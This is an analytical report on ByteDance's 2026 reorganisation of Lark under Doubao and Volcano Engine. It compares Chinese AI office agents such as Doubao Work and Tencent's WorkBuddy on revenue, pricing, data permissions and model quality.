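WorkBuddy was already ahead by then. In the second quarter, 17 desktop office agents in China together had more than 60 million visits a month, according to figures from the research firm Analysys cited by 虎嗅网. WorkBuddy had 21 million, and ByteDance's programming tool Trae was second with 12.8 million. ByteDance's own reorganisation came on 30 July.

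### Will Chinese companies pay?

Chinese companies have never spent much on office software. According to Caijing figures cited by TMTPost, DingTalk had about 200 million monthly users in 2025 and revenue of 4 billion yuan, or 20 yuan per user. Lark earned about 100 yuan from each of its roughly 30 million users, which is still less than the price of two months of Doubao's cheapest subscription.

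Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at AInnovation, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, told Yicai that China differs from the United States in how readily companies pay for software. American companies already pay for a lot of it, so an AI agent can take over from the people who operate it. In China, the seller may first have to persuade a customer to pay for software at all. Zhang added that companies buy to cut costs and become more efficient, and have little interest in trying a new technology for its own sake.

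Some early customers have been disappointed. Online merchants said Alibaba's AI tools distorted pictures of their products and produced text they had to edit, 饶 reports. Some functions also cost extra, which gave the merchants little reason to keep using the tools. They complained before Alibaba launched a version of Qwen Office for merchants in October, so their complaints don't show whether the newer product works better.

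Zhang also thinks AI creates real value only when the seller builds it deeply into a customer's own processes. AInnovation sells this service, so Zhang has an interest in saying this, but the expense of such work is hard to recover. Suppose a factory wants an agent to handle its purchase orders, and the seller sends two engineers for three months at 40,000 yuan a month each, or 240,000 yuan in total. If the factory then spends 5,000 yuan a month on tokens and the seller keeps half as gross profit, the seller needs eight years to recover the engineers' wages. To recover them sooner, it has to charge for the installation, find a customer that uses far more tokens, or reuse the work elsewhere. Zhipu's shift from installing models on customers' computers to selling access online avoids much of this expense, but it leaves customers to do more of the work themselves.

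On the other hand, Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for companies that trade internationally, reached 100,000 paying businesses in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to 程. By November, WorkBuddy's annualized revenue was more than $500 million. 华尔街见闻's *腾讯最新财报，WorkBuddy抢尽风头* puts WorkBuddy's gross margin on paying users close to that of Tencent's cloud business as a whole, excluding the cost of free users.

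虎嗅网 suggests that people in China dislike subscribing to tools but will pay for content and results, so their reluctance to subscribe may matter less than it seems. Its example is Li Yizhou, who earned 175 million yuan in three years by selling courses on AI. Individuals' spending on courses is weak evidence of what companies will spend on software. But charging for finished work instead of access would at least avoid the subscriptions that Chinese customers have resisted.

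### Did spending on consumers fall?

Only Tencent has clearly said that it cut spending on a consumer chatbot. In November Lau told investors that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected and that Tencent had substantially reduced its spending on the app, but gave no amount, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

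Tencent's savings on Yuanbao didn't reduce its total spending on AI. The amount that new products took off its profit grew by more than 70% between the first and third quarters, as Tencent improved its models and advertised WorkBuddy in lifts and on state television. Tencent had given up on Yuanbao, but it was widening its tests of another consumer product, Xiaowei, inside WeChat, where it may not need to pay to attract users.

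This makes it hard to explain the turn to business customers as a way to save money. 虎嗅's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (2026) says investors once feared Tencent would spend too little on AI and now fear it will spend too much. Tencent's shares fell 6% the day after it announced its third-quarter results.

Alibaba added business products without withdrawing from consumer ones. Its AI division lost more in July to September than a year earlier, which Alibaba blamed partly on the rising cost of running the Qwen app. By then the app offered help in more than 20 areas, including travel and shopping. In October Alibaba launched Qwen Go!, a personal agent that carries out tasks across several services. The division's total costs still fell by about 2.3 billion yuan from the previous quarter, but Alibaba hasn't said whether the saving came from the app, the laboratories or the office agent.

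ByteDance has no comparable accounts to check. But Doubao's audience had grown so much by the summer that the company was almost certainly spending more to serve consumers than it had before the gala, even if it was spending less on prizes.

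## What did the reorganisation change, and why was Lark split?

Until 30 July 2026, Lark was one of ByteDance's six main business units, and its head, Xie Xin, reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Xie now reports to Zhao Qi, who runs Doubao, while Lark's salespeople work for Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine. The best reason for the change is that an office agent needs a company's documents, chats and permissions, which Lark already holds. This explains why ByteDance merged Lark into Doubao better than it explains why it separated the people who build Lark from the people who sell it.

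### Who reports to whom?

The other five units were Douyin, TikTok, Volcano Engine, the education business Dali and the games business Nuverse, according to Caixin. Doubao belonged to a separate division, Flow. The July email left Volcano Engine and Doubao in place and divided Lark's staff between them.

| Work | Before 30 July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Building Lark | Xie Xin, reporting to Liang Rubo | Xie Xin, reporting to Zhao Qi |
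| Selling Lark | Lin Chan, within Lark | Lin Chan, reporting to Tan Dai |
| Lark's strategy and marketing | Shi Zhijun, within Lark | Shi Zhijun, reporting to Tan Dai |
| Selling models and cloud services | Volcano Engine, under Tan Dai | Creativity Service Platform, under Tan Dai |

When Zhao took over the Doubao apps in 2025, he reported to Zhu Jun, the vice-president in charge of Flow's products. If he still does, at least two managers now stand between Xie and Liang. The Creativity Service Platform, which sells rented models and office software, takes its name from ByteDance's mission to "inspire creativity". 杨 quotes the company's latest explanation of that mission, which is to turn computing into intelligence and use it to improve creativity and experience.

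People in the industry had expected something like this for months. In February a rumour spread that all of Lark would join Volcano Engine. According to 奇点湃's *飞书走出字节核心圈* (2026), the rumour died down in March, when the OpenClaw craze brought Lark many new users because the agent's developers had made Lark its default messaging app. On 29 June, Liang sent his first letter to all staff in four years and called for fewer barriers between businesses. The email about Lark followed a month later.

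ByteDance kept moving products and people after July. 丁 reports that Doubao and Lark set up a joint department, Doubao Office, which advertised for product managers and engineers to build agents. Caixin's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026) reports that the company transferred similar productivity products one after another before it launched Doubao Work on 25 August. These products appear to include TRAE, a programming tool, and Coze, a platform for building agents.

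It is unclear how far TRAE and Coze had to move. TMTPost's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) said on 30 July that their business editions already belonged to Doubao and that Volcano Engine sold them. Two days later, another TMTPost article placed both tools with Stone, the division that serves programmers. Either way, ByteDance had already tried the arrangement it chose for Lark, in which Doubao runs the product and Volcano Engine sells it.

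In November ByteDance split Volcano Engine in much the same way. The engineers behind Volcano Ark, the service through which other companies use ByteDance's models, moved to a new department in Seed, the division that trains those models. ITBear's *字节跳动新设Seed模型MaaS基础设施部门*, citing an internal notice, says that Volcano Ark is now called Seed MaaS. Its head, Wu Di, reports to Xiang Liang and only secondarily to Tan. Sales and customer delivery stayed with Volcano Engine.

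Tan therefore gained Lark's sales staff in July, and four months later lost many of the engineers who built his main AI service. Putting those engineers beside the model researchers may make each token cheaper to produce, since a model's design largely determines how efficiently it runs. But when a customer reports a fault to a Volcano Engine salesperson, engineers in another division now have to fix it.

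### Lark's rise and decline inside ByteDance

ByteDance moved all its staff to Lark by the end of 2017 and began testing it with other Chinese companies in 2018. When the pandemic sent office workers home in early 2020, ByteDance offered small and medium-sized companies three free years of the commercial edition, according to 丁. In November 2021 Liang combined Lark with two other departments into a business unit that also sold software for hiring, performance reviews, contracts and setting staff goals.

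Lark's position weakened soon afterwards. ByteDance cut more than 1,000 jobs there in late 2022. In March 2023 Liang told employees that Lark and Volcano Engine received at least as much research and development spending as Douyin and TikTok but didn't give a very good return. He also said ByteDance had to serve businesses well if it wanted to be a good technology company. A year later Xie cut about a fifth of Lark's roughly 5,000 staff. Lark's president stepped down in the summer of 2024, and ByteDance didn't appoint a successor. In May 2025 the developers of Lark's personnel software moved to the group's information systems department.

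According to 奇点湃, Lark's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in 2022 to more than $200 million in 2023, and its target for 2024 was over $300 million. Some of the increase may have come from companies whose three free years had run out.

丁 treats Caijing's figure of more than 3 billion yuan for 2025 as annualised revenue, while 奇点湃 treats it as revenue for the whole year, up about 60%. The second reading fits the earlier numbers better, because growth of 60% implies 2024 revenue of about 1.9 billion yuan, or roughly $260 million. That is between the rate of $200 million at the start of 2024 and the target of $300 million for the end. Lark declined to comment on Caijing's report.

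Alibaba's DingTalk had nearly seven times as many users as Lark in 2025, but its reported revenue of 4 billion yuan was at most a third higher. Even that lead is doubtful, because *钉钉全球商业总裁杨猛离任投身蚂蚁，ARR突破2亿美元后为何换将？* (枕边书, 2026) puts DingTalk's annual recurring revenue at just over $200 million (about 1.4 billion yuan) between April and September 2024. DingTalk would have had to nearly triple its revenue in a year to reach 4 billion yuan, unless Caijing's figure includes sales that don't recur, such as hardware. Lark may therefore have earned more from subscriptions than DingTalk.

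Even so, Lark brought in only about 0.2% of ByteDance's revenue in 2025, and it still made a loss after computing and marketing costs. Journalists have estimated that it lost 2.5 billion yuan a year. Xie said in 2024 that the losses were shrinking.

### Does an office agent need Lark?

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to prepare the renewal of a contract for cardboard boxes. The agent has to find last year's contract, count the late deliveries in a shared table, and search the team's chat for the supplier's offer of a 3% discount. It then has to fill in the approval form and send it to the right director. Without access to these records, even an excellent model can only draft a letter with the numbers left blank.

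The agent also needs a record of what the manager is allowed to see, which includes the contract but not the spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries. Lark already stores these permissions and a chart of who reports to whom.

TMTPost divides what such an agent needs into five parts: a model, computing power, data, tools, and a place where employees give it instructions. Volcano Engine could supply the model and computing power, while Lark had the company's messages, documents and permissions, and was already open on employees' screens. Before large language models, the two businesses could send each other customers but had little reason to combine their products. Alibaba tried to join DingTalk to its cloud unit in 2020, and some people in the industry later considered the attempt premature for that reason.

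The strongest argument for bringing Lark and Doubao closer together is that agents, now that they are good enough to use, have to be closely integrated with models and with the software in which people collaborate. Liang made this argument in a rare public appearance on 15 September, at the launch of Lark 8.0, which ByteDance had rebuilt to work with agents, according to Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). He said that information technology has had four great peaks in 50 years (the personal computer, the web, mobile phones and AI), and that each changed how people work together in offices. He gave this need for integration as the reason for the July reorganisation and promised more resources for the business market.

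But integration doesn't always require a merger. OpenClaw's developers, who weren't part of ByteDance, connected their agent to Lark. The business edition of Doubao could already read Lark's documents and group chats before 30 July, while the two teams still had different bosses.

A single team helps most with changes that both products have to make at once. Caixin reported that by September, Lark and Doubao Work used the same accounts, and Doubao Work could use more of the information stored in Lark. Two separate units could have agreed to these changes, but each would have had to delay some of its own plans, whereas Zhao can now decide for both.

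Liang's argument is also less convincing as a reason for the split, because ByteDance could have integrated the software just as closely by moving all of Lark, including its salespeople, into Doubao.

### Competing products and salespeople

Before July, a company that bought Lark from one ByteDance salesperson might have to find another at Volcano Engine to buy access to models. TMTPost says the two sales teams had many of the same customers and competed with each other for large companies and government bodies. Lark's own AI product, Aily, also overlapped with the business edition of Doubao, and the boundary between the two was unclear.

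The merger addresses the overlap between products. According to TMTPost, Lark will no longer develop its own agent, and its AI features will use Seed's models and Doubao's software. ByteDance had recently created some of that overlap by building a business edition of Doubao when Lark already sold AI tools.

Volcano Engine leads the Chinese market for access to AI models, but its share of cloud services as a whole was only 13.4% in 2025, against 40.1% for Alibaba, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan cited by 奇点湃. A shared sales force gives it Lark's contacts at several hundred thousand companies. It is much easier to sell an agent to a retailer that already keeps its stock lists and staff rotas in Lark than to one that has never dealt with ByteDance.

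The benefit to Lark is less certain. In the second quarter, its own salespeople were already selling AI products to more than nine in ten new customers, though that figure doesn't measure how much those customers spent or how many existing customers added AI.

Volcano Engine's salespeople may also find AI models more rewarding to sell than Lark. They would have to sell nearly 7,000 Lark seats at 120 yuan a month to match the revenue from the smallest annual contract for the full version of Seedance in the spring. They have a strong reason to put models ahead of Lark unless Tan has dropped the rule that counts a model sale several times over, or given Lark a similar bonus.

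TMTPost suggests another commercial reason, which is that people who use Doubao at home could bring it to work. Doubao has more than ten times as many users as Lark, so it would matter even if only a small share of them did this. But most employees don't choose their company's software, so ByteDance still has to persuade the manager who signs the contract.

### What happens to seat licences when agents do the work?

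If agents let a customer employ fewer people, the customer also pays for fewer Lark seats. ByteDance can make up the lost revenue by charging for the agents' tokens, if the customer uses enough of them.

A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees pays 120 yuan per seat per month, the starting price of one paid edition of Lark. Agents take over enough routine work that it needs only 800 people. Each agent job uses 5 million tokens and costs 10 yuan, as in the earlier example of combining sales files.

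| Invented case | Seat fees a month | Token fees a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees, no agent | 120,000 yuan | 0 | 120,000 yuan |
| 800 employees, agent included free | 96,000 yuan | 0 | 96,000 yuan |
| 800 employees, 3 agent jobs each | 96,000 yuan | 24,000 yuan | 120,000 yuan |
| 800 employees, 21 agent jobs each | 96,000 yuan | 168,000 yuan | 264,000 yuan |
| 800 employees, free seats, 3 agent jobs each | 0 | 24,000 yuan | 24,000 yuan |
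| 800 employees, free seats, 21 agent jobs each | 0 | 168,000 yuan | 168,000 yuan |

ByteDance recovers the lost seat fees once each employee gives the agent three jobs a month. If everyone gives it one job each working day, ByteDance's revenue from this customer more than doubles. The customer would have little reason to object. If each of the 200 employees cost it 10,000 yuan a month, it saves 2 million yuan a month, far more than its total bill of 264,000 yuan for Lark and tokens.

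The last two rows follow a prediction by a large Lark reseller, who told TMTPost that the basic service would become free and ByteDance would charge for tokens instead. ByteDance would then need 15 jobs per employee a month to earn the original 120,000 yuan. To earn the same profit, it would need 24, more than one per working day, assuming gross margins of 80% on seats and 50% on tokens. The margin on tokens would be lower because each job uses expensive chips, while an extra Lark account costs little to run.

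There is no sign yet that agents have reduced Lark's seat revenue. Caixin reports that Lark's annualised revenue grew at a record pace in the first half of 2026. If any customers needed fewer seats, new customers more than made up for the lost revenue. Lark could also have started charging for tokens without a merger.

The merger, however, removes a conflict of interest. A separate Lark unit that has to protect its seat revenue has little reason to promote an agent that makes seats unnecessary. When Tan is responsible for both seat and token sales, a loss of 24,000 yuan in seat fees and a gain of 168,000 yuan in token fees appear in the same results.

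ByteDance already seems willing to give up some seat revenue. 丁 reports that around the time of the split, Lark's website offered the 120-yuan edition bundled with Doubao's professional version, which starts at 68 yuan, for as little as 99 yuan a month. If the company with 1,000 employees qualified for the lowest price, it could add Doubao for everyone and cut its monthly bill from 120,000 to 99,000 yuan.

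### Did ByteDance demote a successful product?

Many Chinese commentators saw the change as mainly a loss for Lark. 虎嗅网 argues that office software is becoming an accessory to AI, and reports a view that Lark had done nothing wrong but still ended up a level lower. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) described ByteDance as "breaking up" the unit, while ByteDance spoke only of closer coordination.

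Lark's record growth in the first half of 2026 gives this reading some support. It came before the reorganisation, so the merger can't have caused it, and a business doubling its sales doesn't obviously need rescuing. Xie told LatePost in July 2025 that he was planning for 2030 and that no Chinese company selling online software was growing faster than Lark. In 2024 he had said that AI wouldn't change office work dramatically in the short term. Zhao and Tan can now overrule him on how fast Lark should change. He had not commented publicly by the day after the split.

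But the independence Lark lost was already limited. It had gone through two rounds of job cuts, no longer had a president and depended on the rest of ByteDance to cover its losses. Lark's product head, Tong Yao, had reported partly to Zhao since September 2025. A small unit that loses money has to argue for its budget every year, and Liang had made AI the company's first priority in 2026. As part of Doubao, Lark has a much better claim to money and engineers, as long as its work helps Doubao.

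The two best-known foreign examples differ. The American software company Salesforce bought the workplace chat app Slack for $27.7 billion and later made it the main way to use Salesforce's own agents, but 奇点湃 says the results have long fallen short of expectations. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into the office software its customers already used, and charges $30 per user a month for it. ByteDance's plan is closer to Microsoft's, but Microsoft started with a dominant position in office software, whereas Lark has far fewer users than DingTalk even in China.

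The split between product and sales could cause its own problems. Suppose a bank will sign a contract for 20,000 seats only if Lark adds an approval step for large loans. The salesperson works for Tan, who wants the contract, but the engineers work for Zhao, who may prefer that they spend the month on a feature for Doubao. Before July, Xie could settle this alone. Now the two divisions have to agree, and if they can't, the decision may go to Liang.

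### What are the risks for companies that use Lark?

ByteDance promised in July that Lark's products and services would stay the same, and told Caixin in August that existing users would keep their rights and services when it launched Doubao Work. It hasn't said how long the promise lasts or whether it covers prices. Lark 8.0 came out less than seven weeks after the split, so development continues, but ByteDance designed that version around agents. A hospital that uses Lark for shift calendars and leave requests may care more about small improvements to those features, which Doubao's managers now have to weigh against everything else they want to build.

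Data is a more serious concern, because an agent is useful only if it can read a great deal. If someone in finance shared a salary list with the whole company by mistake, the error might go unnoticed for two years because nobody searched for the list. An agent with the same access as any employee could find it in seconds and quote from it when answering an innocent question about the budget.

ByteDance's answer is to include data isolation, permission management and security audits in the business edition of Doubao, according to 杨. Isolation should keep one company's data apart from another's. Permission management limits the agent to what a given employee may open, and audits let administrators check afterwards what the agent did. These are the right kinds of protection, but the first two wouldn't protect the salary list, because its permissions are wrong. The announcement doesn't explain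 how the controls work, mention any outside test of them, or state whether ByteDance may use customers' documents to train its models.

Customers will depend on ByteDance's models as well. If Seed falls behind, as it did in programming until the summer, every AI feature in Lark suffers. ByteDance partly addressed this in November by adding models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek to Doubao Work. Customers can now choose another company's model, but they still buy it through ByteDance.

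Leaving Lark altogether is much harder than changing models. A company would have to move years of documents and chats, rebuild its approval forms and set every permission again. The more work an agent does for the company inside Lark, the more the company would have to rebuild. That is a good reason for ByteDance to want the agent there, and for customers to ask about exporting their data before they sign.

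### What about Lark outside China?

The July announcement uses only Lark's Chinese name, Feishu, so it is unclear whether sales staff in other countries also joined the Creativity Service Platform or whether foreign customers have a new contact. ByteDance has published no separate user or revenue figures for the international version, which it launched in 2019.

ByteDance's main AI assistant abroad is Dola, and the company made Doubao and Dola its two main priorities for 2026, according to Caixin. TechNode reports that the Seed team that adapts models for office tasks and agents works on both. ByteDance could therefore eventually connect Dola to Lark for foreign customers, much as it has done with Doubao in China, though it hasn't announced such a plan. Companies abroad may be more cautious about letting an agent from a Chinese supplier read their internal documents.

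## What has the merger produced so far?

The merger's main product so far is Doubao Work, an office agent that ByteDance launched on 25 August 2026. ByteDance said on 18 November that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses. The merger's contribution to these figures is harder to determine. ByteDance launched the product only 26 days after moving Lark's product team, so its engineers must have built most of the first version before the move. Some of the revenue probably also replaced what customers were already paying for Lark's AI tools.

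### What Doubao Work does

TechNode reports that Doubao Work can split a job into steps, operate the computer with the user's permission, and use a company's material in Lark to produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

Most of this existed before the merger. The professional version of Doubao that ByteDance released in June could already control a computer, use a web browser and run scheduled tasks, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities*. The business edition that some Lark customers were testing in July could answer questions from a company's own files. Doubao Work combines both sets of functions, so it probably replaced the business edition. It is unclear whether the companies in the July test moved over automatically.

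In *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, 龙 demonstrates such a task by asking the June version to tidy a folder of material, find the text for a particular date in one of the documents, and schedule it as a post on an official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. 龙 describes the request and the result, and the steps in between follow from ByteDance's description of the tool.

The user must first authorise control of the computer. The software then lists the files in the folder and passes their names to the model, which determines how to group them. It opens the document, and the model selects the passage under the right date. The software then opens Weibo in the browser, pastes in the text, sets the time and confirms. If the model selects the wrong passage, the company will publish the wrong announcement under its own name, so someone should use the time before the scheduled post appears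 to check it.

### An agent that a whole team can use

On 3 December ByteDance opened a second kind of agent, called "AI colleague", to all business customers on Lark. Doubao Work normally serves one person, but a whole team can give tasks to an AI colleague in a group chat, a document or a meeting. ByteDance had been testing it since September as "Doubao Work Partner".

Setting up an agent resembles hiring someone, according to *入职要老板审批，上班是个e 人，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了* (2026), an enthusiastic review by the technology site 爱范儿, which had tested the feature for three months. An employee gives the agent a name, a department and a direct manager, and chooses which colleagues it can work with. Once an administrator approves, the agent appears in the company directory with its own account. When an editor shares a news story in the site's planning chat, the agent can add background, find similar ideas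 from earlier discussions and enter the story in a Lark table.

Companies can also connect it to software outside Lark, such as systems for customer records or factory production. TMTPost gives the example of a shop chain that needs to restock. Normally each shop reports its stock, a regional office adds up the numbers, and the purchasing department checks them against what suppliers can deliver. An agent with access to all three sets of data could spot likely shortages, draft the order and send it to a manager to confirm.

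A shared agent, or AI colleague, might reveal information to employees who aren't allowed to see it. A personal agent should see only what its user can see, but a shared one has its own permissions. If the finance department gives it access to a salary list, an engineer in the same group chat might get figures from it that Lark would never show the engineer directly. Limiting which employees can use the agent reduces this risk, but only if whoever sets it up thinks to do so.

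More than 1,000 companies have used the feature, including Bosch's Chinese business and the drinks maker Genki Forest. 爱范儿 describes a similar number as trial participants, so many of them may not have paid. Even if they all did, they can't account for most of Doubao Work's revenue, since 1,000 companies would each have to spend 2 million yuan a year to do so.

Evidence that the agent saves money is thin. An AI-generated article on Sina Finance says the carmaker IM Motors cut the time to prepare material for each topic in its supplier reviews from 30 minutes to five. If an employee's time costs 60 yuan an hour, that saves 25 yuan per topic, before the cost of tokens and checking the result. The article doesn't say who measured the saving.

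### What it costs

The published prices for individuals are for Doubao's professional version. They were unchanged two weeks before Doubao Work launched, and they probably apply to it too. ByteDance gave a free 30-day subscription to people who installed the new desktop program or updated the app.

| Plan | Price a month | Allowance for office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | Basic |
| Free, for verified students | 0 | 2.5 times basic |
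| Standard | 68 yuan (38 for students) | At least 5 times basic |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 4 times standard |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 10 times standard |

The student terms come from 凤凰网科技's *豆包推出学生专属优惠，认证后享2.5倍免费额度，专业版38元/月* (2026). The two expensive plans, enhanced and premium, both cost 50 yuan per standard allowance, so a heavy user who upgrades from enhanced to premium gets more use but no further discount.

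In mid-September, people familiar with the plans said that ByteDance would charge companies for Doubao Work entirely by the tokens they use, according to 华尔街见闻's *飞书aily与豆包工作融合后将大幅降价*, which cites the news outlet Jiemian. They also said that ByteDance had closely integrated Aily, Lark's older AI product, with Doubao Work, and that the new product would cost much less. Lark didn't respond to Jiemian's questions.

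By November, companies could buy an AI allowance that all their employees share, and administrators could cap its monthly use, according to the Sina article, which cites Lark's help centre. This suits a company where a few people use the agent heavily and most rarely use it. New customers of the AI colleague get a free allowance for 14 days.

### Is Doubao Work ahead of its rivals?

Tencent's WorkBuddy had more daily users than ByteDance's AI office app and probably earned more in November. Both companies published their figures on 18 November, and Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* compares them.

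| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | Over 8 million | Over 10 million |
| Annualised revenue | Over 2 billion yuan | Over $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) |
| Customers included | Businesses | Not limited to businesses |
| Period used | Not stated | Latest seven days |

ByteDance's revenue figure leaves out individual subscribers. If 5% of Doubao Work's daily users paid 68 yuan a month, they would add about 330 million yuan a year. To match WorkBuddy, ByteDance would need about 1.7 million such subscribers, or 21% of Doubao Work's daily users, a far larger share than usually pays for a chatbot.

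Tencent's figure may be less stable, because it is one week's sales multiplied by about 52. If a company bought a one-year plan for 12,000 yuan that week and Tencent counted the whole payment as that week's sales, the plan would add 624,000 yuan to the annualised figure. If Tencent spread the payment over the year, the plan would add only 12,000. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the calculation used sales from the latest seven days, which could fit either method. WorkBuddy still clearly grew, with revenue from July to September more than five times that of the previous quarter.

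ByteDance called its figure annual recurring revenue, but there are no fixed subscriptions to add up if companies pay by the token, as Jiemian's sources said they would. ByteDance may have counted prepaid allowances or projected a yearly total from recent use.

Tencent said WorkBuddy averaged more than 100 trillion tokens a day in early November, or about 10 million for each daily user. At that level, annualised revenue of 3.4 billion yuan comes to roughly 0.09 yuan per million tokens, less than DeepSeek's lowest price for similar agent work. Tencent must therefore be giving much of this use away, or charging very little for text the model has already processed. ByteDance gave no token count for Doubao Work, so outsiders cannot tell whether its revenue comes closer to covering its costs than WorkBuddy's does.

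Alibaba's Qwen Office can't be ranked here because Alibaba doesn't report the product's revenue separately and Yicai Global gives no user or sales figures for it.

The user counts are also hard to interpret, because neither company said whether a daily user has to complete a task or only open the program. The agent's 8 million users equal more than a quarter of Lark's roughly 30 million users in 2025. Unless Lark's customers adopted the agent extraordinarily quickly, many of the 8 million probably came from Doubao's much larger audience.

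### How much of the revenue is new?

All of Doubao Work's business revenue is only about 7% of ByteDance's annualized AI revenue in July (27.2 billion yuan), and the part that is new revenue is almost certainly smaller.

Lark sold AI long before the merger. A Feishu help page that was online in July 2025 lists two AI plans and separate allowances for meeting notes and Aily. After ByteDance integrated Aily with Doubao Work, it could count existing Aily customers' payments as Doubao Work revenue. An example with three hypothetical customers shows how much difference this could make.

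| Invented customer | Paid for Lark's AI before | Pays for Doubao Work now | Change for ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aily user that moves over at a lower price | 150,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | −50,000 yuan |
| Lark customer that had no AI | 0 | 100,000 yuan | +100,000 yuan |
| Company new to ByteDance | 0 | 100,000 yuan | +100,000 yuan |
| Total | 150,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | +150,000 yuan |

In this example, Doubao Work's revenue is 300,000 yuan, but ByteDance earns only 150,000 yuan more than before. The merger may account for less than that, because the second customer might have bought Aily from Lark's salespeople anyway.

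Lark's earlier growth gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the merger. If its annualised revenue rose from 3 billion to 6 billion yuan in the year to the second quarter, roughly the reported pace, it grew by an average of 750 million yuan every three months. Another three months of such growth would equal more than a third of the 2 billion yuan. Not all of that growth would have come from AI, but the estimate also leaves out existing customers who moved from Aily.

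ByteDance could settle most of this by publishing the combined revenue of Lark and Doubao Work for each quarter of 2026. If the total rose no faster after August than before, Doubao Work mainly relabeled sales that Lark was already making. The number of Doubao Work's paying companies that had no Lark contract in July would also help, since Lark's old sales team was less likely to have reached them.

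The trial of the AI colleague offers a more direct test. ByteDance could compare how spending changed from September to December at companies in the trial and at similar Lark customers outside it. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that volunteer to test an agent are probably already keener on AI. Renewals will also be informative, but customers that signed annual contracts at the launch won't have to decide until August 2027.

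Some product changes are easier to credit to the merger than the revenue is. The integration with Aily came within weeks of the launch, and the AI colleague needs its own place in Lark's directory and permission system. Separate teams would probably have taken longer to do this work.

### How good are ByteDance's models?

ByteDance's own executives say that its models trail the best American ones by a wide margin. In a talk published by the Chinese press on 5 December, Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training ByteDance's models, said that the company was not among the front runners and that the gap to the leading laboratories was still fairly large. Those laboratories had recognised by the second half of 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. They then progressed in programming faster than ByteDance had expected.

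Zhu also described a shortage of data. By industry estimates, the leading laboratories train their models on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. Zhu estimated that a developer has to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion worth keeping. ByteDance's Doubao models together handled about 1,000 trillion tokens every five and a half days in June, and generating text takes more computing than reading it. A company short of chips would have to take that computing capacity from customers or other research.

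Distillation, or learning from a stronger model's answers, would be quicker, but Zhu gave two reasons for refusing it. First, leading models may soon do more of their reasoning in internal calculations rather than readable text, which would leave less to copy. Second, distillation hides mistakes. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of high-quality answers from a stronger model late in training, its own model improves quickly, and the team can no longer tell whether its earlier work was any good.

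The second reason is more convincing, because a company that can't find its own mistakes will have trouble overtaking the model it copies. But the benefit comes only later, and until then ByteDance has to sell weaker models than it could have had.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would need until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest to catch up, ITBear reported on 12 November. ITBear also reported that ByteDance has begun training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, about 18 times as many as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. It attributes all this to unnamed foreign media, so the dates are uncertain. The rest fits Zhu's talk, which also mentions plans for a larger model and the lack of data, but gives no date for catching up.

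In mid-November, Doubao Work's ByteDance models were still Doubao 2.1 Pro and Lite, from the generation the company released in June. 李 reports that ByteDance added outside models on 12 November, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Two months earlier, the product had offered only ByteDance's own models.

Customers may want these models for their price as well as their quality. At the prices developers paid in the summer and autumn, an agent job of 5 million tokens cost about 10 yuan on Doubao 2.1 Pro and between 0.80 and 1.60 yuan on V4.1-Flash. Rates on Doubao Work may be different. According to 华尔街见闻, ByteDance was also developing smaller models to lower customers' bills, and planned to let companies connect models they had bought elsewhere and pay those models' developers directly.

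### Do better models or Lark's customers matter more?

For ordinary office work, access to customers probably matters more. WorkBuddy is the best evidence, because it leads the market while offering models from other developers, including DeepSeek. Tencent used WeChat to reach people, much as ByteDance uses Lark and Doubao. Zhu, who was arguing for larger models, accepted that small ones can do well on everyday tasks and fall short mainly on rare and difficult ones. Writing a weekly report or meeting minutes is an everyday task, and an agent that can find the right files in Lark will often be more useful for it than a more capable one that can't.

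Model quality matters more when the work is difficult. Volcano Engine's large sales force couldn't make up for ByteDance's weakness in programming, whereas Seedance was good enough for ByteDance to charge a high price for it. If companies start giving agents harder jobs, such as planning a factory's production, Lark's files alone won't be enough.

ByteDance can keep such customers by offering outside models, but it earns less from them. For example, if a company pays 10 yuan for a job that ByteDance's own model does at a cost of 5 yuan, ByteDance keeps 5. If the company chooses Moonshot's model and ByteDance has to pass on 8 yuan, ByteDance keeps 2 and needs two and a half times as many jobs to make the same gross profit. Customers who connect a model they bought elsewhere would pay ByteDance nothing for tokens, so it would have to charge them for the agent itself or for Lark.
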